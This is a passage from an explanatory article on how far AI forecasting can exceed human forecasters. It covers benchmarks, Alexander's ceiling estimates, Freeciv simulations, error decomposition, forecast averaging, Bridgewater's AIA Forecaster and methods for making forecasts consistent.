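| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Random guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly. The lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but the lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of about 20 models. None of the people was a superforecaster. The task may also suit language models unusually well, since it amounts to predicting which product descriptions will appeal to a crowd.

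Still, models trained on human writing used the 500-word summaries to make much better forecasts than these people did. The models' rankings also did not closely match the human ones. Correlations between the investors' rankings and those of the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58, while most models in the GPT-5 family correlated with one another at 0.80 or more. This pattern suggests that if AI forecasters have common blind spots, they share more of them with one another than with people.

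The most important comparison for judging whether AI forecasting will stop improving at the human level would be between superforecasters and the best AI systems of 2026. Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions but lets each find their own evidence, and on ForecastBench the questions differ too. A tie on either could therefore hide a difference in how well they reason.

### Whether the human level is special

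Human forecasting ability varies widely. In a second article, Astral Codex Ten places forecasters on a rough version of the Metaculus scale. An average person scores about 0, the combined forecast of Metaculus users 25, a professional 35 and the best team in good conditions 40 to 50. Alexander calls the figures approximate and partly guesswork, but even large errors would leave a wide gap between ordinary and excellent forecasters. An AI system that stopped improving at 35 would have easily passed most people but remained below the best team, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at that particular point.

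AI forecasting kept improving after it reached the level of the average person. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, notes that the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024, behind only the superforecasters, and 22nd by October 2025. The rank depends on how many AI systems entered, but many of them had clearly overtaken ordinary people.

AI's progress past the average forecaster counts against the simplest form of the inheritance argument. Most human writing is by people who forecast no better than average, so a system limited to imitating it should have stopped near that level. A defender could reply that the text also includes the work of excellent forecasters, and that AI learned to imitate them. AI would then stall near the top, where there are few examples left to learn from. This version fits the evidence so far, but it also predicts that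 AI will not clearly surpass the best human forecasters.

De Neufville writes that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections. They also lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience, and they fail to read some web pages that any person can read. De Neufville thinks such easily fixed faults show that AI is not close to its ceiling. The faults do show room for improvement, but not how much fixing them would improve accuracy.

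Chess is the usual example of AI passing through the human range. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving until no person could compete with them. This counts against the idea that AI in general stops improving at the human level. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn from human writing, because the program that won in 1997 relied mainly on searching through moves.

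Mathematics is a closer comparison because the systems involved are language models. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. Nobody had written down the solutions for a model to imitate. De Neufville had doubted that language models were suited to forecasting because they seemed unable to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge. De Neufville dropped that objection once the models began solving such problems.

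Forecasts still can't be checked as quickly or conclusively as chess games or formal proofs. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and get the result of each one as soon as it ends. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. But when an AI forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the outcome may not be known for months, and a single outcome can't show whether 70% was right.

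## Estimates of how much better than humans a forecaster could be

Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the best players, but this does not show how far above the human level a forecaster could get. Alexander estimated this in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He is about 70% confident that AI will end up far beyond the best human forecasters, and gives a 30% chance that it will plateau at or slightly above their level. He estimated the best achievable score by assuming that the remaining gain over humans would be about as large as an earlier gain in forecasting or chess. Depending on which earlier gain he used, he got 56, 65 or 85 on a scale where professional forecasters score 35.

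### The scale

Alexander's scores use the scale on which Metaculus ranks AI models. Metaculus builds this scale from head-to-head scores and arbitrarily sets GPT-4o at zero (Alexander writes GPT-4). His full list of approximate scores follows.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best plain AI model | 20 |
| Best AI forecaster | 30 |
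| Pro forecasters | 35 |
| Samotsvety, the best human team | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The middle of the table is close to Metaculus's own figures, in which the Pros score 36. Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists the plain model Claude Opus 4.5 at 18.

The distance to perfect foresight is less certain. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who answers 50% scores 100 × ln(1/0.5), or 69, head-to-head points below one who knows the answer. In Alexander's table, the gap between them is 120 points. Some of the difference may come from Metaculus's numeric and multiple-choice questions, where leads can be larger. Alexander says that perfect foresight comes to 100 only "by coincidence and generous rounding".

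### From simple models to markets

The estimate of 56 comes from the 2010 study of sports and films, in which prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than simple statistical models. Alexander asks what would happen if AI improved on the best humans by a similar proportion. He gives the answer without the steps, but his other figures lead to the same number:

1. The Pros' Brier score is about 0.12, so their root mean squared error is √0.12, or 0.346.
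2. An error 6% smaller is 0.326, which is a Brier score of 0.106. The gain is 0.014.
3. Always saying 50% is 55 points below the Pros on Alexander's scale and 0.13 worse in Brier score. At that rate, a gain of 0.014 is worth about 6 points.
4. Samotsvety is at 50 on the more generous estimate, and 50 + 6 = 56.

With the 3% that the study found for football, the result would be 53.

Step 3 assumes the scale is linear, but Alexander warns that it isn't. According to a footnote, going from −20 to 0 represents more real progress than going from 0 to 20. If so, a Brier gain of 0.014 near the top is worth more than 6 points, and the estimate of 56 is too low.

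A bigger problem is that the study measured how much markets improved on a simple model, while an estimate of the limit needs to measure how much a perfect forecaster would improve on the markets. Traders did better than the model because they knew about injuries and quarterbacks. An AI system would have to do better than the Pros by reasoning better or finding evidence they had missed, and there's no reason to expect the same percentage improvement from that.

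### From the Pros to Samotsvety

Alexander suggests that in 2010 a score of 35 would probably have looked close to the maximum. Forecasting then attracted more people, some of whom turned out to be exceptionally good, and they developed better tools. The Samotsvety team combined exceptional forecasters with these tools and, by its own figures, scores about 50. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the Pros (15 points), it will score 65.

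According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team won the 2020 and 2021 seasons on the forecasting platform INFER, and luck is a poor explanation for two wins in a row. In 2021 its relative score was −3.259 (lower is better), compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the platform's own professionals.

However, these numbers are hard to place on Metaculus's scale. Two Brier scores for the same question can differ by at most 2, even on Brier's original scale, so a lead of about 3 over the professionals must be a total over many questions. That total shows who won but not how much better a typical forecast was. INFER's professionals were also not the Metaculus Pros, whose score is the 35 in Alexander's sum.

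Alexander calls the team's page "something of an advertisement", since Samotsvety could choose which results to report. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. With 40, the team leads the Pros by 5 points, and the estimate for AI falls from 65 to 45.

Even if the 15-point lead is right, the next improvement might be smaller. Samotsvety gained by recruiting outstanding people from a growing field, and a team that has already recruited them can't repeat that gain.

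### Chess handicaps

The highest estimate, 85, comes from using chess to gauge how far top humans can be from the best possible performance in a skill they have practised for centuries. A chess program starts without some of its pieces, and the size of the handicap that makes the match even measures its advantage. This gives a better idea of the gap than counting wins, because the program would win every game even if it were only slightly better.

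Alexander writes that when chess programs first overtook the world champion in the 1990s, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. Humans now need about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three because the programs may still be improving. Three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He assumes the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros is the same size as that one, and concludes that the best possible forecaster would score about 85.

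The 2.4 figure is plausible for slow games. In November 2025, 19 strong players faced a version of the program Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap play, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, estimates in his report, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even in a slow match with a handicap of a knight, which is worth about three pawns at the start of a game. The world's top players are rated well above that, so their break-even handicap should be somewhat smaller. In an October 2025 forum thread, *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass guessed that it was between two pawns and a knight.

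In fast games the handicap is much larger.

| Leela plays without | Approximate value in pawns | Slow games | Blitz (about three minutes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | even with a player rated about 2600 | beat Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 |
| Rook | 4 | even with a player rated about 2400 | beat top-50 grandmasters: 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 5 | no estimate | lost to only one challenger, Jeffery Xiong, 20–14 |

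Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports Nakamura's knight result and his 9.5 to 4.5 loss at rook odds. The queen-for-knight games are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), where Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

So the gap in pawns between top human chess players and perfect play depends on how long the humans have to think. The same is probably true of forecasters, who may be much closer to their limit after a month on one question than after ten minutes.

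A handicap also measures more than the quality of a program's moves. A program that starts a rook down would lose to a perfect opponent, so it wins only when its opponents make mistakes, which it encourages by keeping the position complicated. In the slow games, people beat Leela at rook handicaps only when their accuracy, as judged by another chess program, was at least 97%. A forecaster can't make a question harder for a rival in this way.

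Converting pawns to forecasting points is the weakest part of the estimate. Chess has no dice or hidden information, so more skill can keep improving a player's results. In forecasting, chance limits how well even the most skilled forecaster can score, and the conversion doesn't account for that limit. If Samotsvety is at 50 and three pawns bring a forecaster to 85, each pawn is worth about 12 points. The five-pawn handicap from the blitz games would then give a score of about 108, which is higher than a forecaster with perfect foresight could get.

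Some readers of Alexander's draft objected that chess is unusually easy to train AI on. He replies that he uses chess only to show how far top humans are from the best possible play, not how easily AI can reach it. This is a fair answer to the objection about training, but it doesn't address the role of chance in forecasting.

### How much depends on one uncertain score

Samotsvety's score enters all three estimates. The table repeats the calculations with the team at 50 and at 40, keeping the Pros at 35.

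| Assumed gain over the best humans | Alexander's result | Samotsvety at 50 | Samotsvety at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As from simple models to markets | 56 | 56 | 46 |
| As from the Pros to Samotsvety | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| As from human to machine chess | 85 | 95 | 55 |

Alexander doesn't show how he got 85. It would fit a Samotsvety score of 47 or 48, but then the middle estimate should be about 60. More importantly, changing Samotsvety's score from 50 to 40 lowers the chess estimate by 40 points, more than the difference between Alexander's lowest and highest results. With Samotsvety at 40, all three estimates are within 15 points of the best humans.

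These calculations alone therefore can't justify his 70% confidence, and he doesn't claim that they do. He says the post explains why he still leans that way, and warns that its arithmetic relied increasingly on AI. It's also unclear whether a score of 56 would count as "far beyond" the best humans. Reeves, who writes in AGI Friday that he expects AI forecasters to become only "slightly superhuman", could accept that score without changing his mind.

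A single average may also hide large differences between questions. Alexander thinks someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to predict almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, but that no amount of understanding would make anyone that sure of who will win a football game between equal teams.

### What an average of 54% means

To make the scores easier to interpret, Alexander imagines a prediction market whose traders are between the Pros and Samotsvety in skill. The market is at 50% on an event that later happens. On such events, he says, a forecaster at the limit would give an average probability of 54% if the limit is a score of 56, 56% if it is 65, and 62% if it is 85. He admits that 54% may sound disappointing.

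It is better than it sounds, because the average mixes good calls with bad ones. Suppose that a forecaster looks at many questions that the market puts at 50%, and says 50% + d on half of them and 50% − d on the other half. If the forecaster is calibrated, events in the first group happen with probability 0.5 + d and events in the second with probability 0.5 − d. Half of all the events happen. Of those, a share of 0.5 + d come from the first group and a share of 0.5 − d from the second. The average forecast on events that happen is therefore

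**(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²**

For an average of 54%, 2d² must be 0.04, so d is about 0.14 and the forecaster gives each event a probability of about 64% or 36%. If 100 questions are split evenly between the two forecasts, about 32 of the 50 events rated at 64% happen, and about 18 of the 50 rated at 36%. The average forecast for the events that happened is about 54%.

The Brier score on these questions is 0.25 − d², since d² is how much the forecaster's information reduces the irreducible error.

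| Average on events that happen | Typical calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the market) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

Calls like these would be valuable. If a trader pays 50 cents for a contract with a 64% chance of paying a dollar, the expected profit is 14 cents, or 28%, before fees. With a 75% chance, it is 50%. The lead would also be easy to detect, since it should reach two standard errors after a little under 200 independent questions for the 54% forecaster and about 50 for the 62% forecaster.

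The improvement need not be spread evenly across questions. A forecaster who knew the answer to 8 questions in 100 and said 50% on the other 92 would also assign an average probability of 54% to events that happen. This might better describe an AI system that occasionally finds a decisive document and otherwise has no more information than the market.

These percentages don't match the scores they are meant to translate. A forecaster at 85 would be about 43 points ahead of the market in the example. If those were ordinary head-to-head points, the forecaster would be giving probabilities of about 93% or 7% on questions the market priced at 50%, and the events that happened would have received an average probability of 86%. Forecasts of 75% and 25% on the same questions would produce a lead of only about 13 points. Alexander doesn't explain the conversion, so the chess comparison could mean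 either a useful improvement or something close to knowing outcomes in advance.

His score also doesn't measure a forecaster's ability to find new questions, because a contest supplies the questions. Alexander expects a very good AI forecaster to notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic.

### Replaying a game to find the limit

All these estimates are guesses because researchers cannot repeatedly rerun history from the same point, the way they can rerun a computer game.

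In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute built a forecasting test on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival states found cities, develop technology and fight. They stop each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report with maps and about 300 lines of data on cities, treasuries, armies and past events. One question was whether Komi, a state with 19 cities, would have more than 25 at turn 240. The computer then plays on, and the researchers score the forecasts at once.

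The first results show some avoidable error. Nine AI models, none newer than late 2025, had an average Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions 30 turns ahead. At 150 turns it was 0.287, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 50%. Irreducible error can't exceed 0.25, so at least 0.037 of their error at that distance came from using the evidence badly. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about facts stated in the reports, so they had not misread them.

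One continuation of each game can't show how much of the other 0.25 was chance. In June, Lee and colleagues proposed measuring this in future work by restarting the same position many times with different random numbers and counting how often the event happens. Alexander wrote in November that replaying a game makes it possible to observe "the entire distribution of outcomes".

Suppose Komi passes 25 cities in 700 of 1,000 replays. The true chance is then about 70%, give or take three percentage points, and the part of the error due to chance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 60% has an expected score of 0.22, of which 0.01 was avoidable. Repeating this for several hundred positions would give the average limit, with no need to wait for a better forecaster.

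A replay starts from the complete state of the game, but the forecaster sees only the report. If the report leaves out an army that is about to attack Komi, the replays may give 30% when the best forecast from the report is 60%. The replays therefore measure the error that would remain for someone who knew the complete state of the game, and the lowest error a reader of the report could achieve is higher. Researchers could estimate the difference by training a statistical model on thousands of games to predict outcomes from the reports alone. They would then have separate figures for the error due to chance, missing information and poor use of the available information, which no contest about real events can provide.

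The test would also need skilled people. In the only human trial so far, ten members of the public forecast quantities such as the number of cities in two games of Freeciv. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, where lower is better, which was slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Superforecasters would probably do better, but they would need practice games first because they know much less about Freeciv than about elections.

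### What would carry over to the real world

If chance accounted for a Brier score of 0.15 in Freeciv, that limit would not apply to forecasts of wars or interest rates. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled states follow set routines, whereas real governments learn from their opponents and can change their plans because of a forecast.

Results about forecasters are more likely to transfer than results about events. If practised superforecasters came within 0.005 of the best score possible from the reports, it would be more plausible that they also use most of the evidence about world events. If they were 0.05 away and an AI system was only 0.02 away, the AI would have made some of the improvement that people had left possible. That would be evidence against a general obstacle at the human level, though the AI's advantage might be specific to a game that supplies neat tables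 of data.

There is some evidence that skill at forecasting events in the game Freeciv transfers to other subjects. Across 30 AI models, Brier scores in Freeciv had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real statistics. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead, too low to distinguish from zero. Short-range success in the game is thus a moderately good guide to a model's ability elsewhere, while long-range success may depend more on the details of Freeciv.

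Lee and colleagues suggest adding other simulations, such as models of epidemics or of people under social pressure. If skilled forecasters came about equally close to the limit in several very different simulated worlds, that would be a better basis than a comparison with chess for estimating their headroom in the real world. The Institute is also testing "what if" forecasts by changing one thing in a saved game and playing on.

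## Combining skills and combining forecasts

An AI system could outperform every human forecaster without having any information that people lack. Forecasting takes several skills and nobody is the best at all of them, so a system that matched the best person at each would beat everyone overall. Averaging many forecasts can also improve accuracy without new evidence. The size of these gains depends on how much of the best forecasters' error comes from poor use of what they know, and on whether human teams have already removed that error.

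### The skills in a forecast

Forecasting whether two countries at war will sign a ceasefire by 31 March takes several skills. The forecaster needs a base rate, which here is how often similar wars have stopped within three months, and domain knowledge about who has to agree and which terms they have already refused. They must read the question's wording carefully, because an announced but unsigned deal would not count. They also need to model the event by breaking it into steps, such as talks, agreement and signature, and combining the chances of each. Finally, they must update by the right amount as news arrives and be well calibrated.

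The table gives an invented example of how much three people's weaknesses in each skill add to their Brier scores.

| Skill | Regional specialist | Statistician | Lawyer | Best of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Domain knowledge | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Reading the wording | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Modelling | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
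| Updating | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Calibration | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

If the irreducible error on these questions is 0.080, the statistician scores 0.106, the best of the three. A system that matched the best of them in every row would score 0.092. It would need both the specialist's knowledge and the statistician's methods, but it would not need any fact that all three people lacked.

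The example assumes that the losses add up, which requires the mistakes to be unrelated. It also gives each person different strengths. If one person were the best in every row, combining skills would gain nothing, and real superforecasters are probably good at most of these things.

A human team can get the same benefit if its members explain their reasons. Suppose the two governments announce a deal, and the specialist and the statistician both put the ceasefire question at 80%. The lawyer notices that the signing ceremony is on 5 April, after the deadline, and says 5%. The median of the three forecasts is still 80%, but once the lawyer points out the date, the others should lower their forecasts to about 5%.

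A system with the best skill in every row would therefore have a smaller lead over a team that discusses its forecasts than over any one person. Both the Pros on Metaculus and the superforecasters on ForecastBench could discuss their forecasts, so they probably already gained some of the benefit of combining skills. An AI system would still have a large advantage in scale, since no team can put a lawyer, a statistician and a regional specialist on each of ten thousand questions.

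### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecast error into three components to explain why some forecasters are better than others. It uses data from the Good Judgment Project, and Tetlock and Mellers are among the co-authors.

They explain the components with a game in which forecasters give the chance that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times. The Brier scores below follow from their examples.

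| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 50% or 0% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | always 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first one (noise) | 50% or 0% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who sees an unrelated toss gives each forecast as often as the one who sees the first toss. Their forecasts therefore vary by the same amount, but the variation improves the score of the forecaster who sees the first toss, because it follows the outcome, and worsens the other's score, because it is random.

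The researchers cannot see which signals a forecaster used on real questions. They assume that each event depends on a hidden total of all relevant signals, including future ones, and happens if the total is above zero. Bias is how far a group's estimates of this total are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the estimates move with the true total, on a scale where 1 means omniscience. Noise is the variation in the estimates that is unrelated to the outcome. Separating bias from noise takes many questions, since a single bad forecast could come from either.

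The estimates below are for forecasts on 140 questions, made 30 days before the outcome. A positive bias means the group overestimated the chance of a change from the status quo.

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

According to the model, the superforecasters' expected Brier score was 46.6% lower than untrained individuals'. Lower noise accounted for 23.5 percentage points of this, lower bias for 15.0 and more information for 8.1. Noise also accounted for about half of the superforecasters' lead over trained teams. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by avoiding random errors than by interpreting the news unusually well.

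They found the same pattern in the project's training course, which taught people to avoid biases such as neglecting base rates. For people working alone, training improved the expected score by about 7%, almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in teams helped in all three ways. Trained people had an information level of 0.45 in teams and 0.31 alone, so team members seem to share what they know.

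Superforecasters also became too sure, near the end of a question, that nothing would change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying too hard to win. A contestant who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, which can improve the chance of finishing first. AI developers can avoid this bias by tuning their systems for average accuracy.

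Noise is also the easiest component for an AI system to reduce, because its developer can run it repeatedly on the same question and average the answers. But in the model, eliminating both the superforecasters' noise and their bias, while leaving their information at 0.60, lowers their expected Brier score only from about 0.130 to about 0.101, a reduction of a little over a fifth. Any further improvement requires forecasts that track outcomes better.

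These figures are only a rough guide, since the superforecasters' actual score was about 0.08, much better than the model implies. The figures also describe individual forecasts, whereas the benchmark that AI has to beat is usually the median forecast of eight or ten people, which is much less noisy.

The 0.40 missing from the information level of 0.60 includes signals that did not yet exist, facts that nobody looked up and facts that people had but failed to use, so it does not measure how much evidence people missed. A system could therefore raise its information level just by making better use of the same evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the model to language models trained with different rewards. Training on the Brier score produced the largest gain in information and little change in noise, while some other rewards increased noise.

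### Why copies of one model add little

Averaging removes only the mistakes that forecasters do not share. Split each forecaster's error into a shared part, which is the same for everyone on a given question, and a separate part that is independent of everyone else's. If the average squared sizes of these parts are S and V, the average of n forecasts has a squared error of

**S + V/n**

The separate part shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the shared part stays the same. The table varies only the mix of shared and separate mistakes. Every forecaster in it is typically off by 10 percentage points, so a single forecast has an avoidable error of 0.0100.

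| Forecasts averaged | Mostly shared (S = 0.006, V = 0.004) | Mostly separate (S = 0.002, V = 0.008) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 |
| No limit | 0.0060 | 0.0020 |

Combining two forecasters whose mistakes are mostly separate works as well as combining any number whose mistakes are mostly shared. Repeated runs of one model mostly share their mistakes, because every run has the same training and usually finds similar articles.

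*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, includes a measurement of this. On ForecastBench questions, single runs of the system scored 0.1182 on average, and the averaged forecast from ten runs scored 0.1140. If the runs follow the formula, V is about 0.0047. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would then lower the score only to about 0.1135, so ten runs captured nine tenths of the possible gain.

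Adding human forecasts to the average helps only if people make different mistakes from the AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the biases of AI models with those of Metaculus forecasters from before ChatGPT, and finds a correlation of 0.87 across question categories. If both groups overestimate the same kinds of event, averaging their forecasts won't correct the bias. However, the comparison covered only five categories, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99.

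Averaging is also a poor way to combine what different people know. In the coin game, suppose one forecaster sees the first toss and another sees the second. If both are heads, each forecaster says 50%, so their average is also 50%, although together they know the answer is 100%. Over many rounds, either forecaster alone scores 0.125 and their average scores 0.094. If they told each other what they had seen, they would score zero.

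Tournament data show the same weakness in simple averaging. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. To get past the limit of averaging, an AI system has to combine the evidence behind its forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

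### Ten bots and 274 bots

In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, close to a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson, and every team of 30 or more did worse than the ten. A team would score about −12 if it gave 62% to events that the Pros gave 70%, and those events happened.

The spring season had a similar pattern. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did steadily worse until the score levelled off at about 50 bots. The scores were too noisy to tell which team size between two and ten was best.

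Human forecasters on Metaculus show the opposite pattern, with the whole crowd beating small groups of its best members. The bots probably differ because the weaker ones tend to be wrong in the same way. In spring, Metaculus itself ran more than a third of them, all with the same prompt. When most members of a team share a mistake, the median contains it too, whatever the team's size. A larger team of bots would therefore need members that are accurate and different from one another, and adding the next bots on the leaderboard does not provide them.

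### Cassi's pipeline

In July, a system from the company Cassi came closest to the superforecasters on ForecastBench. It combines skills as well as forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it first splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. It then retrieves current material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several different models make forecasts, and another language model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

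Different models should make less similar mistakes than repeated runs of one model. In the final step, a decisive fact found by one model can also change the whole forecast, as happened with the lawyer in the ceasefire example. Between January and July, Cassi improved how the system gathers, organises and combines information and connected it to more data sources, but left the overall design much the same. Neither the company nor the Institute has published how much each step contributes, so we can tell from the ranking that the whole pipeline works, but not why.

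Similar methods are common in the Metaculus contests. According to Metaculus, most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and keep it within a minimum and maximum. The limits protect against the very large penalties for confident mistakes.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues published much more detail about their system, which answers each question in four steps:

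1. Ten copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and gives a probability.
2. The system averages the ten probabilities.
3. A supervisor, which is another language model, looks for disagreements in the ten explanations and runs new searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate. Its forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.
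4. A formula called Platt scaling pushes the result away from 50%.

The supervisor's searches improve its forecasts. A model asked only to read the ten forecasts and produce a better one scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The version that searched for missing facts scored 0.1125.

Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, here √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, for example 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and Platt scaling partly corrects this.

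| Forecast on the July 2024 ForecastBench questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor's forecast | 0.1125 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.1110 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |

The difference of 0.0034 between the complete system and the superforecasters could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The system trailed until the last step, Platt scaling, put it ahead. The same formula can also improve human forecasts, but Alur and colleagues report that their system still led when they chose the multiplier that most helped the superforecasters.

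It is unclear how much the supervisor helped the complete system. The published score for Platt scaling applied to the plain average is also 0.1076, so the supervisor's advantage seems to have disappeared after this final correction. On these questions, most of the measured improvement over a single run came from averaging and Platt scaling, which is a fixed formula, and neither required a better understanding of world events.

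The comparison was also a backtest, meaning the researchers ran the system on past questions after many of the outcomes were known. They told the search tools to ignore later material, but this didn't always work. In a search about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024, one tool returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a web page.

Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. When they removed every result that another language model flagged as suspicious, the score of one version of the system changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every heavily flagged question raised the score to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the 0.0034 lead. However, the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample, so some leaks remained.

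A backtest can be misleading if the model's searches reveal outcomes. Alur and colleagues tested a different model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, on a set of prediction market questions, and it scored 0.1076, which would have beaten the market price. They discarded the result after finding that 17% of the model's news searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

### Adding an AI forecast to the market price

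Combining an AI forecast with a market price directly tests whether the forecast contains useful information that the price does not reflect. The combination cannot improve on a price that already reflects all of that information, so if it is more accurate, some of the market's error was avoidable, even if the AI alone is less accurate than the market.

Alur and colleagues ran this test on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology. They made forecasts at five dates for each market, 1,610 in all, and looked for the mixture of market price and AI forecast with the lowest Brier score.

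| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| About two thirds price, one third AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

If the market was at 60% and the AIA Forecaster at 90%, the mixture would be about 70%. The improvement of 0.005 means at least about 4% of the market's error was avoidable. The AI forecast may have included evidence traders had missed, or it may have offset random errors in the price. Either explanation counts against the idea that markets leave no avoidable error.

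The evidence has some weaknesses. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the test had far fewer than 1,610 independent results. Some markets were also small, since the researchers accepted any with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and such contracts usually pay only a dollar each. Most importantly, this was another backtest, and a leaked outcome would look exactly like information the market lacked.

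The test also covered 76 ForecastBench market questions. On these, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 alone and slightly worse, 0.079, with the market price added. But the system had already seen the price on those questions, so we can learn little from this result about whether the price contained new information.

A live test in August 2025 ruled out leaks, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. The researchers did not show the system market prices. It scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed by the end of the test, compared with 0.111 for the market price, but 64 markets are too few to show a real lead. A larger live test of the mixture would be one of the best available checks on whether market prices already reflect all the information.

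### Making related forecasts consistent

Systems that answer each question separately often contradict themselves. One might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 45% chance of winning by at least five, even though any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong, so contradictions reveal avoidable errors before the outcome is known.

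A contradiction between two forecasts does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will fail. The simplest repair moves both to 50%. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, this reduces the total squared error of the two forecasts from 0.04 to 0.02, but the forecast that the bill will pass was correct and is now off by ten points.

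A system can look for the faulty forecast by examining the reasons for each one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write several variants of each question, including its opposite, competing outcomes, and stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them using web searches. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on earlier questions then read all the forecasts and explanations together and revised the probabilities.

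In a test on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, the method reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the kind.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between stricter and looser versions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the explanations | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the original question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Simplest repair of the numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
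| Trained model without the explanations | −2.7% | not shown here |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +5% |
| Untrained model asked to fix the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so perfect consistency was not enough. Most of the gain came from the explanations. Some came from the extra forecasts, so the fairest comparison is with the average of ten runs, which already lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. Training on past outcomes probably contributed too.

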